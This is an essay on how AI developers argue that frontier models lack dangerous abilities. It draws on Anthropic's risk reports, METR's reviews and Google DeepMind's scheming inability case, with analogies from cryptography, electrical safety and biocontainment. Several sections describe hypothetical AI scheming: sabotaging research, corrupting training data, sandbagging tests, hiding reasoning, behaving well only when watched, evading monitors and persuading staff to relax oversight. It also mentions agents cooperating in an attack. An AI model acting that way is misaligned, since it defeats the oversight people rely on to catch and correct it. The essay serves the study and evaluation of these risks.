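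New evidence can end a claim before its date. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case want developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid and to state what behaviour would invalidate it. Goemans and colleagues would attach a written procedure for revising the case when the threats change. A vague forecast is less useful. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that it expected models to reach its High level for cybersecurity "in the near future", but a customer can't tell from this when to ask for a new assessment.

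### The precedent of cryptography

Cryptographers face a similar problem. When they call a cipher secure, they usually mean that breaking it will be too expensive for a stated period, not that nobody could ever break it. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, for an attacker to try. That same year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key within a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The US standards agency, NIST, withdrew DES in 2005.

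Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so cryptographers can measure a margin in bits and convert it into years. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the extra 15 bits offset about 22 years of growth. On this scale, the AI developer in the example has a margin of 1.74 bits.

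NIST now publishes dates in advance. Its 2020 key management guidelines accept 112 bits of security for protecting data through 2030 and require at least 128 bits from 2031. Users therefore have years to replace a cipher before it becomes unsafe. The date also depends on how long the data must remain secret, because an attacker can record an encrypted message today and break it later. Published model weights raise the same problem, because someone can download them today and apply enhancements that others invent years later.

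Cryptographers can calculate how much computation it takes to try every key, but nobody can similarly calculate how much effort it takes to get a dangerous ability out of a model. A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about a model's ability to do laboratory work with viruses. Someone may also find a faster way to break a cipher than trying every key, but cryptographers publish their ciphers and let rivals attack them for years before relying on them. AI companies keep many dangerous-capability tests private and often release a model within months of training it.

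Extra margin is also much easier to add in cryptography than in AI. A longer key usually makes a cipher only slightly slower, and users can still do everything they could before. An AI company that wants more margin may have to sell a less capable model. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer will be working to improve abilities that its safety case assumes are weak.

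## Deciding when the tests no longer settle the question

Test results can stop supporting an inability claim before they show that it is false. Suppose the water-utility company's next model solves the twenty-four shorter exercises and fails the six that take a professional two days or more. No test has shown that the model has the dangerous ability, but the margin is almost gone, and someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

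The company could build harder exercises, but professionals would have to work through each one to show how difficult it is, and the model might soon pass the new exercises too. It could ask people who know both the model and the relevant field whether the model could do the harm. It could make an overall judgement from the test results, expert opinions and experience of using the model. Or it could treat the threshold as crossed and add the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, without settling whether this model is dangerous.

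In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether tests could still show that its models were unable to automate AI research. The company worries that automated research could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, and that models with dangerous aims could do the research.

### A survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it believed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all of research and development. It compared the model with an entry-level researcher, since a model that can't replace the most junior staff can't replace everyone.

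Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on a set of scaled-down research projects, and Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence only below 0.6, a threshold the set's designer had chosen by judgement. The model also scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another internal set.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company reported that none of them thought it more likely than not that three months of work on scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself, lacked the knowledge of the organisation it needed to set priorities, and was poor at revising plans in response to new information.

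### METR's objections

METR reviewed this argument in May 2026 (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Its detailed criticisms mostly concern the survey.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per cent, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

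Five of the sixteen initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting that person as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct this.

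METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up on just the high answers could only lower the count, because nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had imagined too difficult a threshold.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The introduction called the survey a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems.

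It was more concerned about whether staff could judge the matter at all. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent, yet the programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Overrating AI this way would make an inability claim look weaker than it was. But people who misjudge a model's effect on their own work may also misjudge what it could do with a scaffold that nobody has built.

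METR found two gaps in Anthropic's argument, neither of which a better survey would have closed. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument. Anthropic also tried to rule out full automation, but progress could speed up dramatically without it. Models could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research, so replacing every researcher is not a necessary step towards this harm.

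METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. It had measured the model's time horizon on software tasks, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that the model was substantially automating a dangerous field of science. But evidence from public use comes only after release, so it couldn't have supported the decision to release. A state or company that had automated its research might also keep quiet about it.

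The review also didn't cover Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview. METR began work on 6 March, and by the time it published the review, Anthropic had developed this more capable model.

### The same judgement six months later

Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to human research rather than to help from AI, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card in *Section 2*. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't substitute for its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

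In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 was an unreleased model that staff were already using heavily for programming and other work.

Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold. It would now be reached when automating research doubled the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic regarded this as an early warning, well short of the runaway progress it feared most. The new threshold addresses METR's objection about full automation, but no set of tasks can test it directly, because someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

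Anthropic had one new test that still separated its models. In CoBench, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, but that figure is another judgement. Because the problems are already chosen, CoBench also doesn't test whether a model can decide what to work on, which was one of the weaknesses that staff had described in February.

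Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It invited METR to check, and METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

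The question was so hard to settle partly because METR's estimates for October were consistent with values on either side of the threshold. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR put the pace of improvement at about twice that of a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On the central estimate, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate, just below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. The earlier rate may also have included some help from AI, which would make these figures too low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" already looked crossed.

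Asking staff about their productivity would not have settled the question either. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish, but self-reported productivity is a poor guide to how much faster the models are improving.

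Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is some improvement because METR doesn't sell AI models.

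### Treating the threshold as crossed

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may decide to act as though the model has it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It applied stricter protections because it could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It also said that acting early would make the release simpler and let it improve the protections with experience. These protections include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights.

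In July 2025, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence but couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

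As in a safety case, the developer treats the model as unsafe until the developer can show otherwise. Suppose safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent an expected loss of $500 million if the model had the dangerous ability. They are worth adding if the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 per cent, so a developer could be fairly confident that its model lacks the ability and still be right to add them.

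This works best when the safeguards already exist. For automated research, Anthropic had listed measures it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold, including ambitious security projects and logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking the logs for problems. Mowshowitz judged in August that the company was not close to finishing them. If Anthropic had treated the threshold as crossed, it would have had to admit that it was behind on its own plan, so it had a reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

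A developer can also adopt part of the response early. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its threshold for autonomous research, so it committed to writing sabotage risk reports for those models, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). It could write these reports without first deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

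### Getting better judgements from experts

Expert opinion would be more useful if developers collected it more carefully. METR suggests adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. In the example with the $5 million safeguards, the decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 1 per cent, but the lowest answer Anthropic offered covered both.

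METR also recommends larger samples and more detail about how long each person used the model, and with what access. Even if sixteen randomly chosen employees had all answered "no", the calculation used to bound zero successes shows that as many as 17 per cent of the staff could have disagreed. Even unanimous agreement among the staff wouldn't show that the answer is right, because colleagues who read the same internal messages may all make the same mistake. A developer should therefore include experts who don't work for it, and collect everyone's answers before anyone discusses the question.

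The questions should be neutral, without a title or introduction that suggests the hoped-for answer. If some answers need clarifying, the developer should ask everyone the same follow-up question and publish the results from before and after it.

Experts' forecasts can also be scored once the outcome is known. A common method, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives an event a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 45 per cent. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0025 and about 0.20. If it does, they score about 0.90 and 0.30.

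The question must have an answer that someone can check. We may never find out whether a model "could be made into" a replacement for a researcher, because it's possible that nobody will try. A better question is whether the model will complete a particular week-long project by a certain date, as judged by people outside the team.

Past forecasts give little reason to trust experts who have no such record. Forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Since experts have erred in both directions, a developer can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

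METR recommends tracking other signs of progress, such as research spending and gains in training efficiency. These don't depend on anyone's impression of a model, although someone still has to decide what they imply.

### Whether overall judgement is honest or too easily bent

A fixed rule would probably have given the wrong answer in February, which is the best defence of overall judgement. Opus 4.6 had passed the 0.6 mark, but METR, with evidence of its own, agreed that the model couldn't fully automate research. A developer that relied only on the score would have claimed more than the test could show. Anthropic also published the score that counted against it, and later admitted that its confidence had fallen. Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing a lot of information that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

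He also thinks this freedom makes commitments unreliable. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks developers will act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed, but he wants them to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Ratings such as "very low" and "low" have no strict definition either, so nobody can show that a developer has chosen the wrong one.

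Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons illustrates his concern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concluded that they didn't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more accurately, but a company that changes a threshold when its models may already have crossed the old one can't expect outsiders to take the new one's accuracy on trust.

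Mowshowitz accepts that developers will sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending. A developer could still use overall judgement but limit its own discretion by deciding in advance which evidence it will consider, who will judge it, and what result would make it drop the claim. If Anthropic had announced before its survey that four answers above 50 per cent would count as a failure to rule out the risk, the first round of answers would have decided the matter regardless of any later conversations.

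## Arguing that a misaligned model could not cause a catastrophe

Most of the claims so far concern a person who uses a model to do harm. A developer can also claim that a misaligned model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. The developer assumes that the model has harmful aims and would act on them if it could, and then argues that the attempt would fail.

The main worry is *scheming*, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming model might, for example, sabotage safety research or corrupt the data used to train its developer's next model. Both could happen inside the company before release, so the claim has to cover use by staff as well as by customers.

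### Unable to scheme, or unable to do the harm

Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes a catastrophe, if it schemes)

Assuming that the model has harmful aims sets the middle probability to 1, so the developer has to show that at least one of the others is small. To meet the example limit of 0.1 per cent from Clymer and colleagues, a model with a 5 per cent chance of being able to scheme must have at most a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does scheme. Balesni and colleagues expect any such numbers to be badly calibrated at present, and use the formula mainly to organise the reasoning.

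In a *scheming inability* argument, the developer claims that the model can't scheme. To scheme, a model must realise that someone with opposing goals can affect whether it achieves its own. It must then think of a response, such as playing along for now, and carry it out. Balesni and colleagues distinguish models that can scheme only by reasoning in writing that a monitor would easily understand, models that can disguise their written reasoning, and models that can do the reasoning without writing anything down. A model of the first kind can scheme, but the developer can probably catch it.

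This argument also holds only if a model that can't scheme won't cause the same harms in another way. It might cause them if someone tampers with its training. For example, a malicious insider might train a model to put security flaws into code, and the model could then do so without scheming. The developer needs separate evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model couldn't cause the harm even after such training, or that safeguards would catch the harmful behavior.

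In a *harm inability* argument, the developer accepts that the model may scheme but claims that it lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, even if nobody tried to stop it. The tests include those used to assess misuse risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Balesni and colleagues add tests of whether the model can sabotage AI systems or AI research, or persuade powerful people to take extreme actions.

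Harm inability arguments are likely to fail first for models that do AI research. A model that can run experiments and write up the results probably knows enough to sabotage them, so to argue that it can't, the developer would have to claim that the model is bad at the job it was built for. The developer can still claim that the model is bad at keeping secrets, since most of its work doesn't require secrecy.

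### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and others at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument of this kind in May 2025:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting the model runs in. If severe harm requires both, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one.

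Google DeepMind based the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. But a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it, so this premise belongs to a control argument. Inability in the stricter sense also covers a model running on an unmonitored server, where a lack of stealth would offer little protection.

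The company used five tasks to test the model's stealth and eleven to test its situational awareness. In the stealth tasks, the model had to pursue a hidden objective without arousing suspicion, for instance while answering customers' support requests. In the awareness tasks, it had to reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment, and change that environment when something in it blocked a goal.

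*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, gives results for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted each task fifty times. The model never succeeded at eight of the eleven awareness tasks, and it succeeded at most 42 per cent of the time on the other three. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tasks. It succeeded about 44 and 35 per cent of the time on the other two, which the company described as similar to human performance.

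The case therefore depends mainly on awareness, and Google DeepMind attributes the low risk to the model's limited situational awareness. Fifty failures are strong evidence that the model rarely succeeds at a task, though they don't rule out a success rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The 42 per cent is harder to reconcile with a lack of awareness, because it shows that the model could sometimes do what the tests measured. Whether the model "lacks" basic awareness then depends on how many tasks it must pass to count as having it, and Google DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

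An outside group also tested a later preview. It found that the model's ability to scheme was similar to other models', and that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it did scheme. The second finding supports harm inability, so it would still support the company's case if the awareness tests proved misleading.

### What six outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's case, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than those it was written to meet.

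Two of the reviewers considered whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. For both stealth and awareness, they found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that the model couldn't reliably do what the tests measured, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the ability that would matter in real use. These grades are personal judgements not based on numbers, and the two reviewers thought the exercise was more valuable than the grades.

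In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model has to notice that it can't finish its work without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model could also fail these tasks because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Each test covered only one session, but in real use the model might not have to work out its situation by itself, because prompts, stored notes and earlier sessions could supply the facts.

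The stealth tests had similar problems. The reviewers thought that two of the five meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim and that another two were weak evidence against it. One of those latter two measured persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers also wanted the company to show that the model lacked both stealth and awareness. Showing that it lacked either one would be enough if severe harm certainly required both, but the reviewers doubted that it did. A model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, and a model without awareness might be given the information it needed. If the company showed that both abilities were missing, its conclusion would still hold if only one of them turned out to be necessary.

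### Do accidents refute the premise about stealth?

Google DeepMind's case includes the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered by citing two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million.

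Whether these are counterexamples depends partly on what counts as severe. The reviewers set the minimum at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so the CrowdStrike outage qualifies but the Knight Capital incident does not. Google DeepMind has elsewhere defined severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which may exclude the CrowdStrike outage too.

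The premise was also meant to cover scheming, the subject of most of Google DeepMind's text, in which a model does damage on purpose and has to keep people from noticing. Large companies approve enormous numbers of software changes, and occasionally a disastrous mistake gets through. These accidents don't show how often reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur may leave signs of intent that an honest mistake would not.

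The accidents do weaken the premise, though, because they show that a single approved change can do billions of dollars of damage and that ordinary checks sometimes miss such a change. A model that makes thousands of changes might need to get only one harmful change through, which could take much less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of. The reviewers mention a closer example in passing, the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions from his managers. It is far from clear that only the most skilled people could have done the same.

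The accidents weaken the case's top-level claim most, because it is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose this broad wording on purpose because it believed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. They recommend narrowing the claim to scheming or adding arguments that cover the other routes to severe harm.

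Even the narrower claim would need better support for its comparison with employees. The reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of reasoning for it, without the threat modelling and examples listed in the case's diagram. Google DeepMind had itself given reasons for doubt, including that AI agents may act faster than people and get less supervision. In one of the company's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

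### How Anthropic's claim changed

Google DeepMind based its conclusion entirely on inability. Anthropic (2025) combined inability with a claim about trustworthiness in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also claimed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. On trustworthiness, it claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

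Anthropic supported the claim about concealment with three tests. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless task while secretly completing a harmful one. When allowed to reason in writing at length, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task, which made it much easier to catch than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose without a weaker model noticing. It usually either made the sabotage obvious or did the research adequately. Anthropic said it wasn't highly confident in its elicitation and that better prompts might noticeably improve the model's performance, so the failures are only moderate evidence of inability.

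The company concluded that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable and secret work, but less about harms that a model could cause with a single action. The CrowdStrike accident suggests that harms of the second kind could be large.

By April 2026, Anthropic was assessing a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the model could do a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. It also says that staff used the model so widely that it had opportunities to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. On concealment, the summary claims only that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence.

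Much of that evidence came from earlier models. Anthropic believed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors couldn't reliably hide coherent harmful goals across a large volume of use. Nobody had seen the warning signs of such goals, so the company inferred that its way of building models tends not to create harmful goals. It expected the same of Mythos Preview, but gave this reasoning less weight than before because capability had increased more than in previous releases. It rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

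Anthropic's first claim in its August 2026 Risk Report was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the pilot, the company had used its models' poor ability to conceal their actions largely to argue that sabotage would fail. By 2026, it also needed this claim to trust its other evidence, because a model that is good at hiding things could behave well only when watched and might also evade monitoring.

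### The risk of arguing in a circle

A developer that has seen no misbehaviour can conclude that its model has no harmful aims only if the model couldn't have hidden them. The developer may argue that it couldn't because it failed tests of concealment, but a model with harmful aims might fail those tests on purpose. If the developer dismisses this possibility because the model has shown no harmful aims, its argument is circular.

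Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance that a model has harmful aims, and nobody then sees any misbehaviour:

- If a model with harmful aims would hide them successfully only 5 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 0.6 per cent.
- If it would hide them half the time, her estimate should fall to about 5 per cent.
- If it would always hide them, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent, however long people have watched the model.

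Balesni and colleagues argue that a developer can't claim a model is unable to sandbag when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case thought the company had made an error of this kind, because it acknowledged that the model might be sandbagging but gave no reason to rule this out.

In its pilot report, Anthropic asked of each claim whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. On concealment, it argued in part that Opus 4 was too unreliable at complex tasks to keep up such a deception. It also gave reasons to think the unreliability was real that don't depend on the model having good aims. Anthropic had trained the model hard to be reliable, and a model that was deliberately underperforming would have had to resist that training. Reliability had also improved gradually from one model to the next, without the sudden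 change that would suggest a model had begun to fake its limits.

This argument isn't circular, because it ultimately rests on evidence that a scheming model would have found hard to fake. But it depends on the model being unreliable, so it gets weaker as models improve. Mythos Preview could do work that takes a specialist days, so a developer could no longer assume that it was incapable of a complicated deception.

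Anthropic also answered that all three tests of concealment monitored the model's reasoning in some form. To fake its failures, Opus 4 would have had to decide to do so without writing anything down. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, but conceded that the written reasoning didn't always reflect what influenced the model. It also said that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that monitoring a model's reasoning couldn't rule out sandbagging if the model could scheme without writing anything down.

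A developer can also use evidence from older, weaker models. Anthropic considered whether a model might decide it couldn't risk being caught and do nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because a less skilful model would have tried something similar earlier and visibly failed. This argument works only if capability grows gradually enough that models that scheme badly appear before models that scheme well. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing models at regular intervals of general capability. A jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview could skip the stage at which models try to scheme and visibly fail.

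The best evidence would not depend on the model's cooperation. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, although Anthropic had done only a limited amount of this on its recent models. They can also train models to be misaligned on purpose. Anthropic did this with versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But it warned that the result might not hold for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

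### Why misuse is easier to rule out

Barnett and Thiergart argued that capability tests are easier to justify for misuse by people than for models that act on their own. When the worry is misalignment, the model being tested is also the suspected attacker, so it may have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

A misaligned model also starts in a better position than most human attackers. A criminal has to break into an AI company, whereas the company gives its own model access to code and data so that it can do useful work. The company may also run thousands of copies, which can work together as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Misuse is harder to rule out in one respect, because people who have stolen a model's weights can use them on their own computers without hiding from the developer, while a model inside the company has to avoid notice. But a developer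 that relies on this difference is making a control argument, because it depends on its monitoring.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes an attempt to use Google DeepMind's case to make a practical decision. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the staff of an imaginary robotics company whose chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company's robots would work alongside people, so the agent had to pose a very low risk of injury, and any damage from faulty code had to stay below $10 million.

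The team found serious objections to Google DeepMind's case and had no way to answer them, so it restricted the agent to the product development team and built a new case around added measures to detect and prevent harm. The new case was unfinished, because the team had little evidence that these measures would be adequate. It therefore had the imaginary company decide only whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence, and left the decision about deployment for later. This was one trial, and the paper doesn't recommend that every developer abandon inability arguments in favour of safeguards.

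## Building a system that cannot do the harm

In *engineered inability*, a developer chooses a harm in advance and builds a model without an ability that the harm requires, for example by leaving certain texts out of the training data. Google DeepMind, by contrast, trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to be capable, then tested whether it happened to lack the abilities that scheming requires.

Suppose two models each fail the same sixty attempts, one because its developer designed it to and the other for no known reason. The failures are the only evidence about the second model, but a reviewer can also examine why the first one fails, for instance by searching its training data for texts that the developer claims to have removed. This matters because no practical number of tests can show that a success rate is very low. A reviewer who knows the cause also knows what would end the inability. For example,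 a model that fails because it has never read about a subject might succeed if someone gives it the texts.

Engineers and biologists made claims of this kind long before AI developers did.

### Circuits too weak to ignite a gas

A spark from a faulty sensor in a coal mine or refinery can ignite gas and cause an explosion. One protection is *intrinsic safety*, which limits the electrical energy in a circuit so that even its strongest spark is too weak to ignite the gas. The international standard, IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), describes such circuits as "incapable of causing ignition" of the surrounding atmosphere.

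The claim starts from the measured minimum energy that a spark needs to ignite a gas. This is about 0.3 millijoules for the most flammable mixture of methane and air, but only about 0.02 millijoules for hydrogen. Designers therefore limit the circuit's voltage and current, and the energy its coils and capacitors can store.

The circuit must also remain safe when parts of it fail. At the lowest of three levels of protection, according to NSW Government's *Intrinsic safety Ex i*, the equipment must be unable to cause ignition in normal operation. At the middle level, it must also stay safe with one "countable" fault, meaning a failure in a part that meets the standard's construction rules, and at the highest level, with two. At both higher levels, examiners assume that parts which don't meet the rules have failed in whatever way is most dangerous.

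The standard also applies a safety factor. In the version that the Bureau of Indian Standards published as *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2006), the factor is 1.5 for a circuit with zero or one countable faults, and 1 for a circuit with two. For a circuit with a coil, testers can apply the factor by raising the current to 1.5 times its worst-case value. The energy stored in a coil is proportional to the square of the current, so this multiplies the energy by 2.25.

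Examiners study the circuit diagrams to find the worst case, then connect that circuit to an apparatus that repeatedly makes and breaks contact between tungsten wires and a metal disc in an explosive gas. As a positive control, they check the apparatus with a reference circuit that should ignite the gas. A typical test makes about 1,600 contacts. If none ignites the gas, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.19 per cent on the chance of ignition per contact, which wouldn't be very reassuring by itself. Most of the confidence comes from the physical limit and from testing a circuit more dangerous than the real one.

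The claim can also hold only under certain conditions. The IEC standard covers equipment that is intrinsically safe only when it runs on battery power with the mains disconnected. It also covers some equipment outside the dangerous area, because a fault there could send too much energy down the wires into that area.

### Bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory

In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of moving genes between species. Much of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the scientists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread. They recommended using weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) included this recommendation in its guidelines.

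The guidelines required that, in a class of weakened bacteria called EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA, either by surviving or by passing it to another organism. This limit applied under laboratory conditions meant to represent the natural environment.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built a strain called χ1776 to meet this limit. It couldn't make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so a growing cell would normally burst unless its growth medium supplied the acid. An early version sometimes survived by producing a protective slime, so Curtiss removed genes needed to make the slime. He had known why the cells should die, but he still needed experiments to find out how they might survive. He also used deletions because a chance mutation can restore the function of a damaged gene but not a missing one.

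Biologists could test the survival limit directly by putting cells in a medium without the nutrients they needed and counting the survivors. If none of 300 million cells survived, the rule of three would support a limit of one in 100 million. A millilitre of dense culture holds more than 300 million cells, but 300 million AI test runs at $10 each would cost $3 billion.

Laboratory conditions could still differ from those in a gut or a sewer, so the guidelines defined a stricter class, EK3, which required further tests in animals and other relevant environments. The protection also made χ1776 delicate and slow to grow, and so unpleasant to work with.

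Outsiders could challenge specific parts of both claims by asking whether someone had measured the limit correctly, whether the margin was large enough, or whether another part might fail. Nobody has measured how much a model can know before it is able to help someone make a weapon. The closest measure for AI is how much work it takes to restore the missing ability. This resembles the work needed to break a cipher, except that researchers have to estimate it from the attacks they happen to try.

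### Filtering dangerous material from training data

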